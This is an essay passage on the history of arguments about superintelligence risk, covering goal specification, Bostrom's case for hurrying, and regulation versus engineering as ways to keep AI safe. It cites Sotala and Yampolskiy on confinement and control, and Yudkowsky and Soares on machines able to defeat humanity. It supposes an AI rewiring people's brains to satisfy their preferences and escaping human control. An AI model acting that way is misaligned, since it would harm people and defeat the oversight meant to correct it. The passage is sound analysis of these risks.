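The argument assumes a machine with one clear top goal. Bostrom acknowledged that human beings have competing drives and may have no top goal, and for this reason he advised builders to give a superintelligence an explicit one. Developers have not done so. They train the most capable systems on enormous amounts of text and then reward the behaviour they want, and they can't tell what goal, if any, the system has acquired. Park's review of Rees's book began with the power blackout of August 2003, which he blamed partly on a grid that had grown by "evolution rather than design" until nobody fully understood it. Today's AI systems are more like that grid than like the carefully specified machine imagined in 2003.

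Writing down a good goal is also very hard. In their survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), Sotala, a MIRI researcher, and Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at Louisville, explain that philosophers have found no satisfactory formal statement of human values. A machine told to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible might alter their brains so that they wanted only things that were easy to provide. Bostrom suggested asking the superintelligence to work out what people would want after thinking about it for a very long time. Programmers would then not have to define every value, but this works only if the machine already has the goal of answering honestly and acting on the answer.

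Bostrom also wanted the machine's goal to serve everyone. He wrote that its creators could fail by building a machine that served only themselves. Kaczynski had imagined a small elite controlling the machines, and Joy had quoted the passage without proposing any specific way to prevent this. Bostrom treated it as a problem for the designers to solve, although designers who wanted power for themselves would be the least likely to do so.

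### Whether to hurry

Bostrom concluded that the overall risk was lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", which is almost the opposite of Joy's advice. He thought that if it was feasible, somebody would probably build it sooner or later, so people would have to take the gamble eventually. A friendly superintelligence could then protect them from other dangers, such as war with nanotechnology.

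Suppose, to use invented numbers, that superintelligence carries a 30 percent risk of extinction whenever people build it, that nanotechnology carries a 10 percent risk, and that a friendly superintelligence would remove the risk from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 30 percent. If nanotechnology comes first, people face its 10 percent risk and then, if they survive, the 30 percent risk from superintelligence, for a total of 37 percent. On these assumptions, Bostrom is right to hurry.

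If a delay gave researchers time to reduce the risk from superintelligence to 15 percent, the total risk with nanotechnology first would be 10 percent plus 90 percent of 15 percent, or 23.5 percent, and people should wait. The two orders would be equally dangerous if the delay reduced the risk from superintelligence to about 22 percent. Bostrom's advice depends on how much safer a delay would make the design, and on the danger from nanotechnology being large and near. That danger has not appeared in the two decades since, while AI has advanced rapidly, so the case for hurrying is weaker than it was in 2003.

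### An engineering problem that laws won't solve

Peter argued in his 2005 review that AI is "more of an engineering problem" than a legal one. If he was right, a judge like Posner had little to contribute, and the important work was the kind Yudkowsky and Bostrom were describing.

Laws can influence whether engineers solve the problem of safe design before somebody builds the machine, though Peter was right that no legislature can write a machine's goals. A government can license the most dangerous work, forbid a project until its builders show that they have a safe design, or pay for research that companies neglect. Posner thought that slowing technology might be the right response to scientific accidents. Such a delay gives engineers more time to work on the problem.

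Peter's other criticisms of Posner support this reply. He complained that Posner did little to fix the bad incentives that keep people from preparing for disasters, and that he overlooked scientists' tendency to dismiss concerns about harm from their own research. Engineers with the same tendency may fail to look for a safe design or may persuade themselves that they already have one. Law and economics can address incentives. Peter, who described himself as somewhat libertarian, preferred markets in which people bet on future events, but a court or a licensing agency could also require evidence from someone other than the builder.

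A more serious objection is that researchers might need to study fairly capable machines to learn how to control stronger ones. A law that stopped all progress would then postpone the solution along with the danger. Park made a similar point about medicine. If HIV had appeared a decade earlier, doctors could not have detected the infection until patients developed the full symptoms of AIDS. Lawmakers can partly avoid this delay by restricting only the most powerful systems and allowing research on weaker ones. That works as long as results from weak machines still apply to strong ones, and people who think the design must work the first time doubt that they will.

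Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey sorts proposals into measures by society, external constraints on a machine, and designs that make it safe from within. For the medium term, they favoured regulation, confining the machine, building systems that only answer questions, and giving machines deliberate weaknesses that make them easier to control. For the long term, they thought the most promising approaches were having machines learn human values and building them with minds like ours. On this view, regulation and confinement protect people while researchers work on a lasting design, and Posner's institutions and Yudkowsky's programme are parts of the same plan.

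Yudkowsky, who had proposed a design to address the danger in 2001, later became much less hopeful about design. In their 2025 book, he and Soares argued that engineers can make their mistakes only on machines too weak to defeat humanity, and that the methods they learn there must then work the first time on a machine that is strong enough. They didn't think anyone was close to being able to do this. By 2025 Yudkowsky was asking governments to stop the work by treaty.
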